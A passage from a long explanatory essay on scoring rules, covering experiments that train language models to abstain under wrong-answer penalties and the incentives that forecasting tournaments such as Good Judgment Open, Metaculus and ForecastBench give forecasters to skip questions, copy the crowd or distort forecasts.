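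|---|---|---|
| 30% | no | 17% |
| 50% | yes | 31% |
| 60% | no | 4% |
| 75% | no | 1% |
| 90% | yes | 0% |

A model that follows the rule can't answer fewer questions at a 30% threshold than at a 50% threshold. The choice of training thresholds may have caused this problem. Only 3.3% of the training examples at the 90% threshold had an answer as the target, so the model had learned to answer almost never at that threshold and sometimes at the other, which gave it little basis for interpolating between them.

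Moon then trained another copy at thresholds of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Its coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose, and its decisions contradicted each other on only 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the first version. At thresholds of 40% and 60%, which it hadn't seen, it scored better than it would have by abstaining on every question. But this was a single run with 50% more examples, so the improvement might not come from the additional thresholds. The copy also failed a test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions at new thresholds didn't match the training rule closely enough.

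In both versions, the learned caution depended on the wording of the prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the first version's coverage at the 75% threshold from 1% to over 93%. The second version also went back to answering 93% of questions.

The first version may also have learned which questions are hard in general rather than which ones OLMo 3 was likely to get wrong. A control copy trained on another model's successes and failures chose which questions to answer about as well. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at the unseen 75% threshold than it would have by abstaining on every question. Training Qwen on its own results also worked better than training it on another model's. This was one run on 500 questions, but it shows that the method doesn't fail on every model.

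### Rewarding stated confidence

A developer can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately and apply the threshold afterwards. Damani and colleagues proposed a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. In its simplest form, the reward is *c* − (*r* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *r* is the stated confidence. As with the Brier score alone, reporting confidence honestly earns the most on average.

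With an honest report, the average reward is *p*², so the model gains by finding better answers. It never gains by withholding one, because an answer that is almost certainly wrong loses almost no reward if the model reports that low chance of being right. Abstention has to come from a cut-off applied later, which lets one model serve every threshold.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model in this way on the same mathematics problems and compared it with their separate copies.

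| Penalty | Stated confidence with a cut-off: right / wrong / abstained | Separate copy: right / wrong / abstained | Advantage of the separate copy, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 / 11.3 / 0.0 | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | +4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | +4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 | +18.6 |

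If confidence were perfectly calibrated and both models found the same answers, the two methods would make the same decisions. The large gap at a penalty of 10 comes partly from poor calibration near the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 83% to 91% withdrew answers to 41% of the questions, but about 92% of those answers were right, so on average they were worth giving even at a penalty of 10. Keeping the cut-off at 83% would have closed about a third of the gap. Recalibrating the stated confidence on problems with known answers might also have narrowed it.

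A model trained to state its confidence can learn to give the same number for nearly every answer. Moon trained three copies of OLMo 3 with supervised examples, and two of them stated 29% almost every time. This reduced their overconfidence but gave no basis for choosing between answers.

Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate selector, a copy of Qwen3-14B that they trained on 8,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer was right. The original model was told to answer all 2,000 TriviaQA test questions and gave usable answers to 1,784. A program then released the answers whose calibrated confidence exceeded the threshold. These covered 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of them were wrong. One of the models trained by reinforcement learning answered 31.0% of the questions, but 25.7% of its answers were wrong. Because coverage was nearly equal, the difference reflects the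 quality of the answers. The two methods used different amounts of data, though, so this doesn't show that selectors are better in general.

Reinforcement learning in that study mostly made the model answer fewer questions. Before training, Qwen3-14B answered 79% of questions and got 43% of those wrong. The best trained version answered 28% and got 22% of those wrong. About 54% of the answers it dropped were wrong, not much more than the 43% expected if it had abstained at random.

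### What carries over to new questions

A tendency to abstain usually carries over to new questions, but the ability to judge when answering will improve the score is harder to transfer. Wei and colleagues trained Llama on CRAG, then tested it with documents on three other question sets. The version that did not lose a point for abstaining made fewer errors than the version that did: 25% rather than 41% on NaturalQuestions, 15% rather than 37% on HotpotQA, and 16% rather than 74% on MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, however, it still got slightly more questions wrong than right, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

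Mohamadi and colleagues trained their medical models on questions with a median length of nine words, then tested them on patient descriptions with a median of 114 words. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, selective accuracy was 57%, 73% and 86%, above the threshold each time. Both sets consisted of multiple-choice medical questions, so this was a fairly mild test of how well the models handle a change of format.

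The results from Terven and colleagues were worse. On NQ-Open, the selector released answers to only 9.5% of questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. It scored below zero, the score for leaving every question blank, and so did all four versions trained by reinforcement learning. The grading may explain some of this, because it required an exact match with a listed answer. In a sample of replies, the researchers found 19 correct answers to NQ-Open questions that had been marked wrong. Correcting those grades brought the selector's score closer to zero but not above it.

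### What frontier models would add

These experiments show that a training reward can make a model guess or abstain, but not that benchmark scores made today's leading models guess. The models tested had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and most questions had short answers that a program could check. Mohamadi and colleagues note that the developers of frontier reasoning models haven't documented their reward functions, so outsiders can't tell whether those rewards already credit abstention.

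A larger model might estimate its chance of being right more accurately and make better use of a stated penalty. Other parts of its training, such as learning from human preferences, might also give it a stronger tendency to answer rather than abstain. Training copies of a frontier model with different rewards would help separate these effects.

Such a test should include ordinary conversations, in which users rarely tell a model that it can say "I don't know". Mohamadi and colleagues told their models this in every prompt, and Terven and colleagues also named an abstention reply in their prompts. These experiments therefore don't show whether the learned caution would persist without the reminder.

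## How forecasters gain by skipping hard questions

Forecasting tournaments let people choose their questions, so a forecaster judged by her average can improve it by question-picking.

Suppose a tournament has a hundred yes-or-no questions. Fifty of the events have a 5% chance of happening and fifty have a 50% chance. Nadia and Tom both know these probabilities exactly. Nadia answers every question, and Tom answers only the fifty at 5%. Nadia can expect an average Brier score of 0.149 and Tom can expect 0.048. Lower is better, so Tom looks three times as good. Nadia would finish ahead only if at least 14 of the fifty unlikely events happened, because a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the events are independent, the chance of that is about one in ten million.

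If an event has a true probability *q* and a forecaster states *f*, her expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)².

The term (*f* − *q*)² is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. It is zero when *f* = *q*, which is why the Brier score is proper. The term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how unpredictable the event is. It equals 0.0475 at 5% and 0.25 at 50%. The forecaster can't change this term with her forecast, but she can keep it out of her average by skipping the question. A classifier's selective accuracy rises for the same reason when it abstains on uncertain cases.

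Forecasters who answer easy questions can get better scores than forecasters who know more. Suppose Ines answers the same fifty questions as Tom but says 35% each time, when the true figure is 5%. Her expected average score is 0.0475 + 0.30², or about 0.138, which is still better than Nadia's, even though Nadia got every probability right.

### Which questions to skip

Sempere and Lawsen prove which questions a forecaster should skip to protect her average. Suppose she has answered *n* questions with an average Brier score of *B*, and she knows that the next event has probability *q*. If she answers, she can expect a new average of

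(*nB* + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*n* + 1),

which is worse than *B* whenever *q*(1 − *q*) > *B*. Now write *B* as *p*(1 − *p*), with *p* no greater than 50%. Since *q*(1 − *q*) rises until *q* reaches 50% and then falls symmetrically, it is larger than *p*(1 − *p*) exactly when *q* lies between *p* and 1 − *p*. She should skip every question in that range, even though she knows the probability exactly.

If her average is *B*, solving *B* = *p*(1 − *p*) gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 4*B*))/2. With an average of 0.16, the square root is 0.6 and *p* is 0.2, so she should skip any question where her forecast would be between 20% and 80%.

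Their second theorem is about forecasts that worsen a forecaster's average whatever happens. The best score a forecast can get is the square of its distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is closer, so a forecast of 45% scores at best 0.45², or about 0.20. If a forecaster's average is *b*², any forecast between *b* and 1 − *b* is certain to make it worse. With an average of 0.16, that range is 40% to 60%. A forecast of 30% would improve her average if the event doesn't happen, scoring 0.09, but would score 0.49 if it does. Its expected score of 0.21 is still worse than 0.16.

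| Average Brier score | Answering worsens the expected average | Answering worsens the average whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | never | never |
| 0.21 | 30% to 70% | 46% to 54% |
| 0.16 | 20% to 80% | 40% to 60% |
| 0.09 | 10% to 90% | 30% to 70% |
| 0.0475 | 5% to 95% | 22% to 78% |

Anyone can get an average score of 0.25 by always saying 50%, so a forecaster with that average loses nothing by answering a question whose probability she knows. A forecaster with a better average who answers only questions likely to improve it will have to skip more and more of them. If her average is 0.16 after 100 questions and she then answers 100 more at 10%, she can expect it to improve to 0.125. She should now skip everything from about 15% to 85%, including questions at 17%, which would have helped her average before.

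This discourages forecasts on the questions where people are likely to need them. For a charity deciding whether to evacuate its staff, a good estimate of whether a ceasefire will hold is much more useful when the chance is 40% than when it is nearly certain. Sempere and Lawsen argue that tournaments shouldn't reward skill at finding easier questions. They see a related idea in the advice of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to help. But that advice doesn't favour the safest questions, because hard work adds little when the answer is obvious.

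### Waiting until the answer is obvious

Forecasters can also choose when to answer. On Good Judgment Open (GJ Open), a public forecasting site, people can update their forecasts until a question closes. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the site calculates a Brier score for each day on which a forecaster has an active forecast, then averages the daily scores. Days before the forecaster's first forecast don't count.

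Suppose a question is open for 100 days. For the first 90 days the event has a 50% chance of happening, and then news makes one outcome 99% likely. Someone who gives the right probability every day can expect an average Brier score of 0.226, while someone who does so only after the news can expect 0.010. (GJ Open's figures would be twice as high, because it adds the squared differences for "yes" and "no".) Lewis (2023) points out in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* that a forecaster can bring her score as close to 0 as she likes by forecasting the obvious just before questions close.

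GJ Open does prevent one kind of selection. Forecasters can't delete a forecast or withdraw from a question, so they can't drop questions they are doing badly on.

### Subtracting the crowd's score

A relative score cancels out the advantage of easy questions. If the crowd states *m*, the forecaster's expected Brier score minus the crowd's is

(*f* − *q*)² − (*m* − *q*)².

The unpredictable part, *q*(1 − *q*), is the same for the forecaster and the crowd, so it cancels. A negative relative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd. If she knows the true probability, her expected relative score is −(*m* − *q*)², so her advantage depends only on how wrong the crowd is.

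GJ Open runs on software from Cultivate Labs. Its relative score takes the forecaster's average daily Brier score, subtracts the median forecaster's, and multiplies the difference by the share of days on which she had an active forecast. Lower scores are better. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, object to how this score treats bad forecasts. In their two-day example, two people give a 25% chance to an event that then happens. The one who forecast on both days scores 0.50, while the one who waited until the second day scores 0.25, despite having had more time to gather information. A forecaster who expects to do worse than the median therefore benefits from waiting, or from not answering at all.

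Averaging relative scores across questions brings back the incentive to skip. By Sempere and Lawsen's third theorem, a forecaster with an average relative score of *r* should answer only if she expects to score below *r*. They observe that good forecasters tend to have relative scores of −0.05 or lower. A forecaster at −0.05 who knows the true probability can expect another answer to improve her average only if the crowd's forecast is off by more than √0.05, or about 22 percentage points. On GJ Open's doubled scale, the figure is about 16 points.

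A confident crowd can seldom be that wrong. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster correctly says 0%, her relative score is 0² − 0.05² = −0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen print −0.00125 because they mistakenly halve the square. GJ Open's scale would give −0.005. All three are much closer to zero than −0.05, so the error doesn't affect their argument.

Small corrections to the crowd's forecast can matter a lot outside the tournament. Lewis gives the example of a crowd that forecasts 2% when the right figure is 8%. A forecaster who says 8% scores 0.006 worse than the crowd 92% of the time and 0.114 better the other 8% of the time. Her expected advantage is only 0.0036, even though the crowd has understated the risk by a factor of four.

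The logarithmic score gives more credit for correcting such errors. It gives an average of 0.053 for correcting a crowd from 2% to 8%, and 0.020 for correcting it from 50% to 60%. Under the Brier score, the correction to 60% is worth more, 0.010 against 0.0036. Lewis worries that greater sensitivity to rare events would encourage people to say that these events definitely won't happen, and to collect small gains until one does. With a proper rule, that strategy loses on average, but the loss may not show up in a short record. A logarithmic relative score also leaves an incentive to skip questions, because a correction worth less than the forecaster's average would still make that average worse.

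### Averages and totals

Ben Roesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, replied to Sempere and Lawsen's criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that relative scoring encourages people to forecast where they can improve on the crowd, which is what the company wants. He added that there is no need to make people answer every question, because someone who skips one effectively gets the median score.

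Whether he is right depends on what the site does with the relative scores. Suppose a forecaster has answered 20 questions with an average relative score of −0.05, for a total of −1. The table shows what she can expect if she answers one more question and knows its true probability.

| Crowd's forecast | True probability | Relative score | New total | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | −0.0900 | −1.0900 | −0.0519 |
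| 30% | 50% | −0.0400 | −1.0400 | −0.0495 |
| 2% | 8% | −0.0036 | −1.0036 | −0.0478 |
| 5% | 0% | −0.0025 | −1.0025 | −0.0477 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | −1.0000 | −0.0476 |

Every correction improves her total, so Roesch's defence holds for totals. But her average improves only in the top row. Correcting even a 20-point error by the crowd makes her average worse.

When scores are averaged, skipping a question has the same effect as getting one's own average score on it, rather than the median score. This reverses the incentive for weak forecasters. Someone with an average of +0.05 can improve it by copying the crowd's forecast, which scores 0 but adds no new information.

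Forecasting sites use both total and average scores. GJ Open's tournament leaderboards add up relative scores and count a skipped question as 0, so Roesch's argument applies to them. Sempere and Lawsen agree that adding up the scores removes the problem described in their third theorem. Metaculus also ranks forecasters in its tournaments by total score. But the large number near the top of a GJ Open profile is the forecaster's average Brier score over the questions they answered, and forecasters can still improve it by choosing which questions to answer. GJ Open's FAQ dates from August 2023.

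Beneath that figure, GJ Open shows the median forecaster's average for the same questions and days. Lewis considers the comparison a fairly reliable guide to whether someone is better than the typical forecaster, but not to how much better. In his experience, political questions on the site attract weaker forecasters than technical ones do. If the crowd is typically wrong by 20 points on political questions and 5 points on technical ones, a perfectly informed forecaster has an average advantage of 0.04 on the political questions and 0.0025 on the technical ones. Two people with the same ability could therefore have very different records, depending on which questions they answer.

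Using total scores leaves a milder problem, because forecasters have limited time. In the forum discussion, Sempere gave the example of a question on whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. If the crowd says 3% and the true probability is close to 0%, correcting it improves a forecaster's score by only 0.0009, or 0.0018 on GJ Open's scale. A forecaster with a spare hour will gain more by working on other questions, even though the difference between 0% and 3% matters to the people living below the dam. In some experiments, Sempere and his colleagues multiplied the scores on questions they considered more important, to make small corrections worth the effort.

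Another commenter in that discussion pointed out a risk in looking for questions on which the crowd seems badly wrong. Crowds tend to be accurate, so a forecaster who strongly disagrees with one is usually the one who is wrong. Suppose she says 40%, the crowd says 10% and the true probability is 20%. The crowd was wrong too, but her expected relative score is 0.04 − 0.01 = +0.03, which is worse than if she had skipped the question.

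### What forecasters actually do

There is little published evidence on how much forecasters choose questions to improve their scores. In the closest study, *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (2017), Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues added data on which questions people chose to a statistical model of forecasting ability, and found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones. If people were mainly protecting an average Brier score, the best forecasters would have the most reason to skip. But the finding doesn't rule out question-picking, because enthusiastic people may both practise more and answer more, and the number of questions someone answers doesn't show whether they avoided the ones near 50%.

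*An IRT forecasting model*, by Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), estimates forecasters' expertise in relation to the features of the questions they answered. Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where it helps examiners compare candidates who answered different questions. It can make comparisons between forecasters fairer, but adjusting for the questions people answered doesn't show why they chose them.

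The direct evidence that forecasters choose questions strategically is anecdotal. Lewis mentions one superforecaster (a title that the company behind GJ Open gives its most accurate forecasters) who reported choosing questions in a way similar to what Lewis describes. That shows at least one skilled forecaster noticed the incentive, but it doesn't show that many act on it.

Roesch accepts that relative scoring sometimes has imperfect incentives, but says that getting people to forecast at all has been a much bigger problem. He is well placed to know, but he gives no figures and was defending his own company's rule. The two problems are hard to tell apart in the data, because a skipped question looks the same whether the forecaster was busy, knew nothing about the subject or wanted to protect her average. An organiser could separate them by randomly showing some forecasters averages and others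 totals, then comparing how often each group answers questions near 50%.

When comparing two forecasters' averages, it doesn't matter why one of them skipped questions. Tom's 0.048 is just as misleading if he skipped the fifty hard questions because he was on holiday.

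## Scoring tournaments so that skipping brings no advantage

Tom's advantage disappears if the organiser scores everyone on all hundred questions and treats each skipped question as a forecast of 50%. His fifty blanks then score 0.25 each, so he can expect an average of 0.149, the same as Nadia, as it should be, since they know the same things. Ines, who says 35% when the true figure is 5%, has a worse expected score than both, at 0.194.

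To run a tournament this way, the organiser fixes the list of questions, announces a baseline forecast *b* for each, and gives anyone who skips a question the baseline's score. Each forecaster's final score is the total over the whole list. Dividing the total by the number of questions doesn't change the ranking, because that number is the same for everyone.

### What a forecaster gains by answering

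Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q*. She expects the baseline to earn a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*b* − *q*)² and an honest forecast to earn *q*(1 − *q*). By answering, she therefore expects to gain

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*b* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*) = (*q* − *b*)².

By answering honestly instead of skipping, a forecaster expects to gain the square of the difference between her probability and the baseline. A square is never negative, so she never expects to score better by skipping, and skipping makes no difference to her expected score if she agrees with the baseline. With a baseline of 50%, a forecaster who believes the probability is 60% expects to gain 0.01 by answering, and one who believes it is 90% expects to gain 0.16.

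Any proper scoring rule works in the same way. Let *S*(*f*, *q*) be the expected score for stating *f* when the probability is *q*, with higher scores better. Answering honestly gains *S*(*q*, *q*) − *S*(*b*, *q*). This can't be negative, because *b* is just another forecast she could have made, and a proper rule gives none of them a better expected score than the honest one. With the logarithmic score, the gain is

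*q* ln(*q*/*b*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *b*)),

or about 0.37 for a belief of 90% and a baseline of 50%.

Skipping can still be sensible if answering takes time. Suppose a forecaster would say 50% now, the same as the baseline, but expects an hour's reading to move her to either 30% or 70%. The reading would improve her score by 0.04 on average. If it would only move her to 45% or 55%, the improvement would be 0.0025, and she could probably spend the hour better on another question.

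The derivation also assumes that her beliefs are accurate. As with relative scores, answering helps on average only if her forecast is closer to the true probability than the baseline is.

Finally, the forecaster has to know the baseline when she decides whether to skip. Suppose the baseline is the crowd's forecast, which the organiser keeps secret, and the question is about chemistry. A forecaster who knows no chemistry might believe 50% but expect the chemists to settle on either 10% or 90%. If the chemists are calibrated, their forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.09, while hers has one of 0.25, so she should skip the question and take their score.

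### Choosing the baseline

The baseline determines what kind of knowledge earns points. Suppose a tournament question is whether a certain government will fall this year. The true probability is 10%, governments have fallen in 20% of past years, and the crowd's forecast is 12%.

| Baseline | Expected gain from saying 10% | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16 | knowing anything about the event |
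| Base rate, 20% | 0.01 | knowing more than the historical record |
| Crowd, 12% | 0.0004 | knowing more than the other forecasters |

A baseline of 50% is simple and leaves no room for dispute, but it gives generous scores for common knowledge. Anyone who says that a huge earthquake almost certainly won't hit Japan next week gains nearly 0.25 points. Totals therefore depend heavily on how many questions people have time to answer.

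A base rate removes most of these easy points, but the organiser has to decide which past cases to count. If coalition governments fall in 35% of years and this government is a coalition, forecasters can gain just by looking up that figure.

When the crowd's forecast is the baseline, people earn points only by improving on it. Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling in the crowd's median forecast on every question a person skips, then reporting that person's average Brier score over all questions. This ranks people the same way as adding up their scores relative to the median forecast and counting each skipped question as 0. They point out that this method doesn't reward people for forecasting first, when there is no crowd to rely on.

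### Copying the crowd

A relative score can make copying the crowd better than skipping. Sempere and Lawsen's fourth theorem is that, under a rule that subtracts the average of the other forecasters' Brier scores, a forecaster should enter the crowd's average forecast rather than leave a question blank, even if she knows nothing about the subject. In their printed proof, they mistakenly subtract the score of the average forecast instead of the average of the scores, and they describe the Brier score as strictly increasing, which is false when the event happens. The theorem is still correct, because it depends only on the Brier score being convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards.

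Let the other *n* forecasters state *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, with an average of *m*, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Writing each *p*ᵢ − *x* as (*p*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *x*) and squaring gives

(1/*n*) Σ(*p*ᵢ − *x*)² = (*m* − *x*)² + (1/*n*) Σ(*p*ᵢ − *m*)².

The cross terms vanish because the differences from an average add up to zero. Someone who copies the average scores (*m* − *x*)², so her relative score is

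−(1/*n*) Σ(*p*ᵢ − *m*)².

A forecaster who copies the average of the others' forecasts gets a relative Brier score equal to minus the variance of those forecasts. Negative relative scores are good, so she gains whether or not the event happens, unless the others all agree exactly. For example, if three people forecast 20%, 40% and 90%, their average forecast is 50%. Their Brier scores average 0.337 under either outcome, and the copier scores 0.25, so she gains 0.087.

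The logarithmic score also rewards copying the average forecast, although the gain under this score depends on the outcome. Copying the median is less safe. If the other forecasters say 10%, 10% and 90%, the median is 10%, and someone who copies it does worse than the others' average score if the event happens.

An organiser can remove the guaranteed gain from copying the crowd's forecast by subtracting that forecast's score instead of the average of individual scores. Copying then scores 0, the same as skipping. GJ Open subtracts the median forecaster's score, which has nearly the same effect because, on a yes-or-no question, the median score on any one day belongs to the median forecast.

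Copying can also make the crowd slower to respond to news. Suppose ten people research a question and say 30%, and ten others copy them. News then moves the researchers to 70%, but the copiers don't update. The average is now 50%, although everyone who has read the news says 70%. Giving recent forecasts more weight reduces this problem. Sempere and Lawsen also see some benefit in newcomers starting from the crowd's forecast and adjusting it slightly, since the adjustments may contain information and the newcomers may become better forecasters with practice.

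The usual remedy is to hide the crowd's forecast at first. Metaculus does this on many tournament questions, and sometimes gives the hidden period extra weight when it calculates how much of the time a question was open someone had a forecast on it. In a November 2023 design document, Metaculus said the hidden period usually lasted two or three days, though it could last weeks in some tournaments. Once it ends, people can copy the crowd for the remaining months. A stricter version, which Metaculus calls a spot score, counts only the forecast active at one moment, normally when the crowd's forecast becomes visible. This removes the benefit of copying the crowd later, but also any reward for updating after that moment.

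Hiding the crowd's forecast brings back the chemistry problem. A forecaster who suspects that others know more can't copy them, so she may expect a better score from skipping, which earns 0, than from an honest attempt. An organiser who wants everyone's independent opinion could score forecasts against a public baseline, such as 50%, until the crowd's forecast appears.

### How Metaculus scores forecasts

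Metaculus has two main scores, both based on the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, the Baseline score for giving probability *p* to what actually happened is

100 × (1 + log₂ *p*).

A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. An unanswered question adds nothing to the total, just as a 50% forecast would, so this is baseline substitution with *b* at 50%.

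The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's. Higher is better, and the scores on any question add up to 0. Metaculus says its Community Prediction, a median that favours recent forecasts, has a positive Peer score because it is better than most of the forecasts behind it. Copying it therefore tends to beat skipping, though not necessarily on every question.

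Metaculus applies the same principle to time by averaging each score over the question's whole scheduled duration and counting 0 for the period before someone's first forecast. So a forecaster who waits until halfway through can earn at most half the points that an equally good forecast would have earned from the start.

The average has to cover the scheduled life even if a question ends early. Suppose a minister has a 10% chance of resigning in exactly two weeks and will otherwise stay all year. If she resigns, the question closes at once. A site that averages only over the days a question was open would give the opening forecast *f* full weight if she resigns, but only 2/52 of the weight if she stays. A forecaster who correctly says 0% after the second week would therefore choose *f* to minimise

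0.1(1 − *f*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *f*².

Under GJ Open's rule, the best forecast here is 74%, although the true probability is 10%. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in 2021. Dividing the total score by the question's scheduled length gives both outcomes the same weight and makes 10% the best forecast again. Metaculus does this by counting a score of 0 for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close, so a correct forecast can earn a surprisingly small score.

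Metaculus also publishes rankings across the whole site. Its *Medals FAQ* describes a Baseline ranking by total score, which favours people who answer many questions, and a Peer ranking for people who answer fewer. Metaculus first tried a plain average for the Peer ranking, but the leaders had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. It then required 30 questions, and the leaders had answered barely more than 30.

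The solution was to fill each short record with imaginary questions that score 0. Metaculus now divides a forecaster's total Peer score by her total coverage, or by 30 if her total coverage is lower than that. Her coverage of a question is the fraction of its lifetime for which she had a forecast, and her total coverage is the sum of these fractions over all questions.

This rewards answering more questions only up to a point. Suppose a forecaster has answered 20 questions from start to finish and averaged +20 on them. Her ranking score is 400/30, or 13.3. A score of +5 on another question raises it to 13.5. If she has already answered 40 questions with the same average, her ranking score is 20, and another +5 lowers it to 19.6. Metaculus acknowledged in its design document that the average could discourage strategic users from answering some questions. As a remedy, it considered letting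 people decide, before their first forecast on a question, whether it would count. That would remove the reason to withhold forecasts, but people would still choose which questions determine their rank.

### Comparing people who answered different questions

A scoring rule can give people no reason to skip and still measure their skill poorly. Suppose a virologist answers 20 questions about epidemics and improves on the crowd by 0.04 on each, for a total of 0.8. A retired teacher answers 400 questions across all subjects and improves on the crowd by 0.003 on each, for a total of 1.2. Neither can gain by skipping, and the teacher has contributed more in total, but a hospital looking for advice about an epidemic should ask the virologist.

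Averaging scores still rewards skipping, because it favours people who answer easy questions. Difficulty adjustment tries to correct for this by estimating how badly a typical forecaster would have scored on each question and subtracting that estimate from each person's score.

One method, two-way fixed effects, treats each score as the sum of a number for the forecaster and a number for the question. Suppose lower scores are better, and Alma answers only an easy question and scores 0.05, while Boris answers only a hard one and scores 0.20. Clara answers both and scores 0.10 on the easy question and 0.30 on the hard one. Judging by Clara's scores, the hard question adds 0.20. Subtracting that from Boris's score leaves 0, so he ranks above Alma despite his worse raw score.

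This comparison depends entirely on Clara. If she happened to know a lot about the easy question, the hard one would look harder than it was and Boris would get too much credit. With more people in Clara's position, such accidents matter less. But the method still assumes that a better forecaster has the same advantage on every question, which may be false if some people are good at politics and others at economics. It also can't compare two groups of forecasters if no question or forecaster connects them.

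### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests how well AI systems predict future events. Its 1,000 questions are updated regularly, and none has a known answer when forecasts are due. In the original comparison, people and language models answered the same 200 questions, and expert forecasters beat the best model by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

Since then, AI systems have been answering new questions that the human experts never saw. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that plain Brier scores worked while everyone answered the same questions but not once the sets differed. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, therefore adopted an adjusted score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a 2026 paper that uses the benchmark, gives the formula as

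adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

Adding the average difficulty back keeps the numbers on a familiar scale.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Metaculus. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, found that the main leaderboard measures the difficulty of these questions by the Brier score of the market's own forecast. The adjusted score is therefore a relative score, with the market's forecast in place of the crowd's. Models must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and ForecastBench enters a forecast of 50% for any they skip.

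Those two rules leave little room for picking questions to gain an advantage, but they don't prevent copying. ForecastBench shows the systems on this leaderboard a market forecast from ten days before the deadline. On 3,175 market questions with known outcomes, that forecast had an average Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.25 for a blank. In August 2026, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better on market questions than they would have by copying the forecast. ForecastBench's own test models scored about 16 points higher on its 100-point scale when they saw the market forecast, but still did slightly worse than if they had copied it.

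A model's market score can therefore look respectable even if the model added nothing to the information in its prompt. Dominus recommends showing the copier's score on the leaderboard. He cautions that a forecast close to the market's doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster could reach the same figure independently.

He also found that forecasters' advantage or disadvantage against the market differed between easy and hard questions, although the adjustment assumes it is the same. When the market's Brier score on a question was higher by 0.10, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.067, so forecasters looked better against the market on questions where the market scored poorly. A system that happened to get more of those questions would have an advantage.

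This matters when comparing people with machines. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and 57 of the market questions in it had known outcomes by August 2026. Some AI systems had answered about 3,000. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* calls the comparison extrapolated rather than head-to-head. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but its description is accurate. The different mix of questions seems to have had little effect here. Dominus estimated that correcting for it would change the superforecasters' average score relative to the market from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour.

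The scale on which ForecastBench now publishes its results causes more confusion. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. It fell because new questions raised the average difficulty, which the formula adds to everyone's Brier score, so only scores published on the same day are comparable.

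Kučinskas and colleagues also wrote that the index was strictly proper. After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that this was an error, because taking a square root isn't the same as multiplying by or adding a constant. On a single question, if a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, the expected index is 58 for an honest forecast and 70 for a forecast of 100%. The order of the leaderboard isn't affected, since a lower Brier score always gives a higher index. But training a model to maximize the expected index could make it overconfident.

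### Prizes for the top places

All these rules assume that forecasters want the best expected score, but a prize for first place gives them a reason to maximize their chance of winning instead. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so her estimated chance of winning rises to 80%.

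Prizes can make skipping attractive again. Suppose Ruth leads a tournament by 0.1 with one question left. She believes the event has a 90% chance of happening, while her only close rival has forecast 70%, which is also the baseline. An honest forecast would improve her expected score by 0.04, but if the event didn't happen, her rival would overtake her. If she skips, they get the same score on the question and she is certain to win.

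Some competitors plan this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball results, said he modelled his rivals' likely entries and then looked for the entry most likely to win a prize. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament between a perfect forecaster and 30 others. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest and 17.3% when she distorted two forecasts. The benefit of distorting a single forecast was much smaller in tournaments with more than about ten questions.

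Relative scores and prizes also discourage cooperation. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he commented less than before, especially in tournaments with prize money, because it was better for him not to share. A forecaster could also raise her own relative score by making bad forecasts from extra accounts, which would also raise the scores of everyone else who forecast on those questions.

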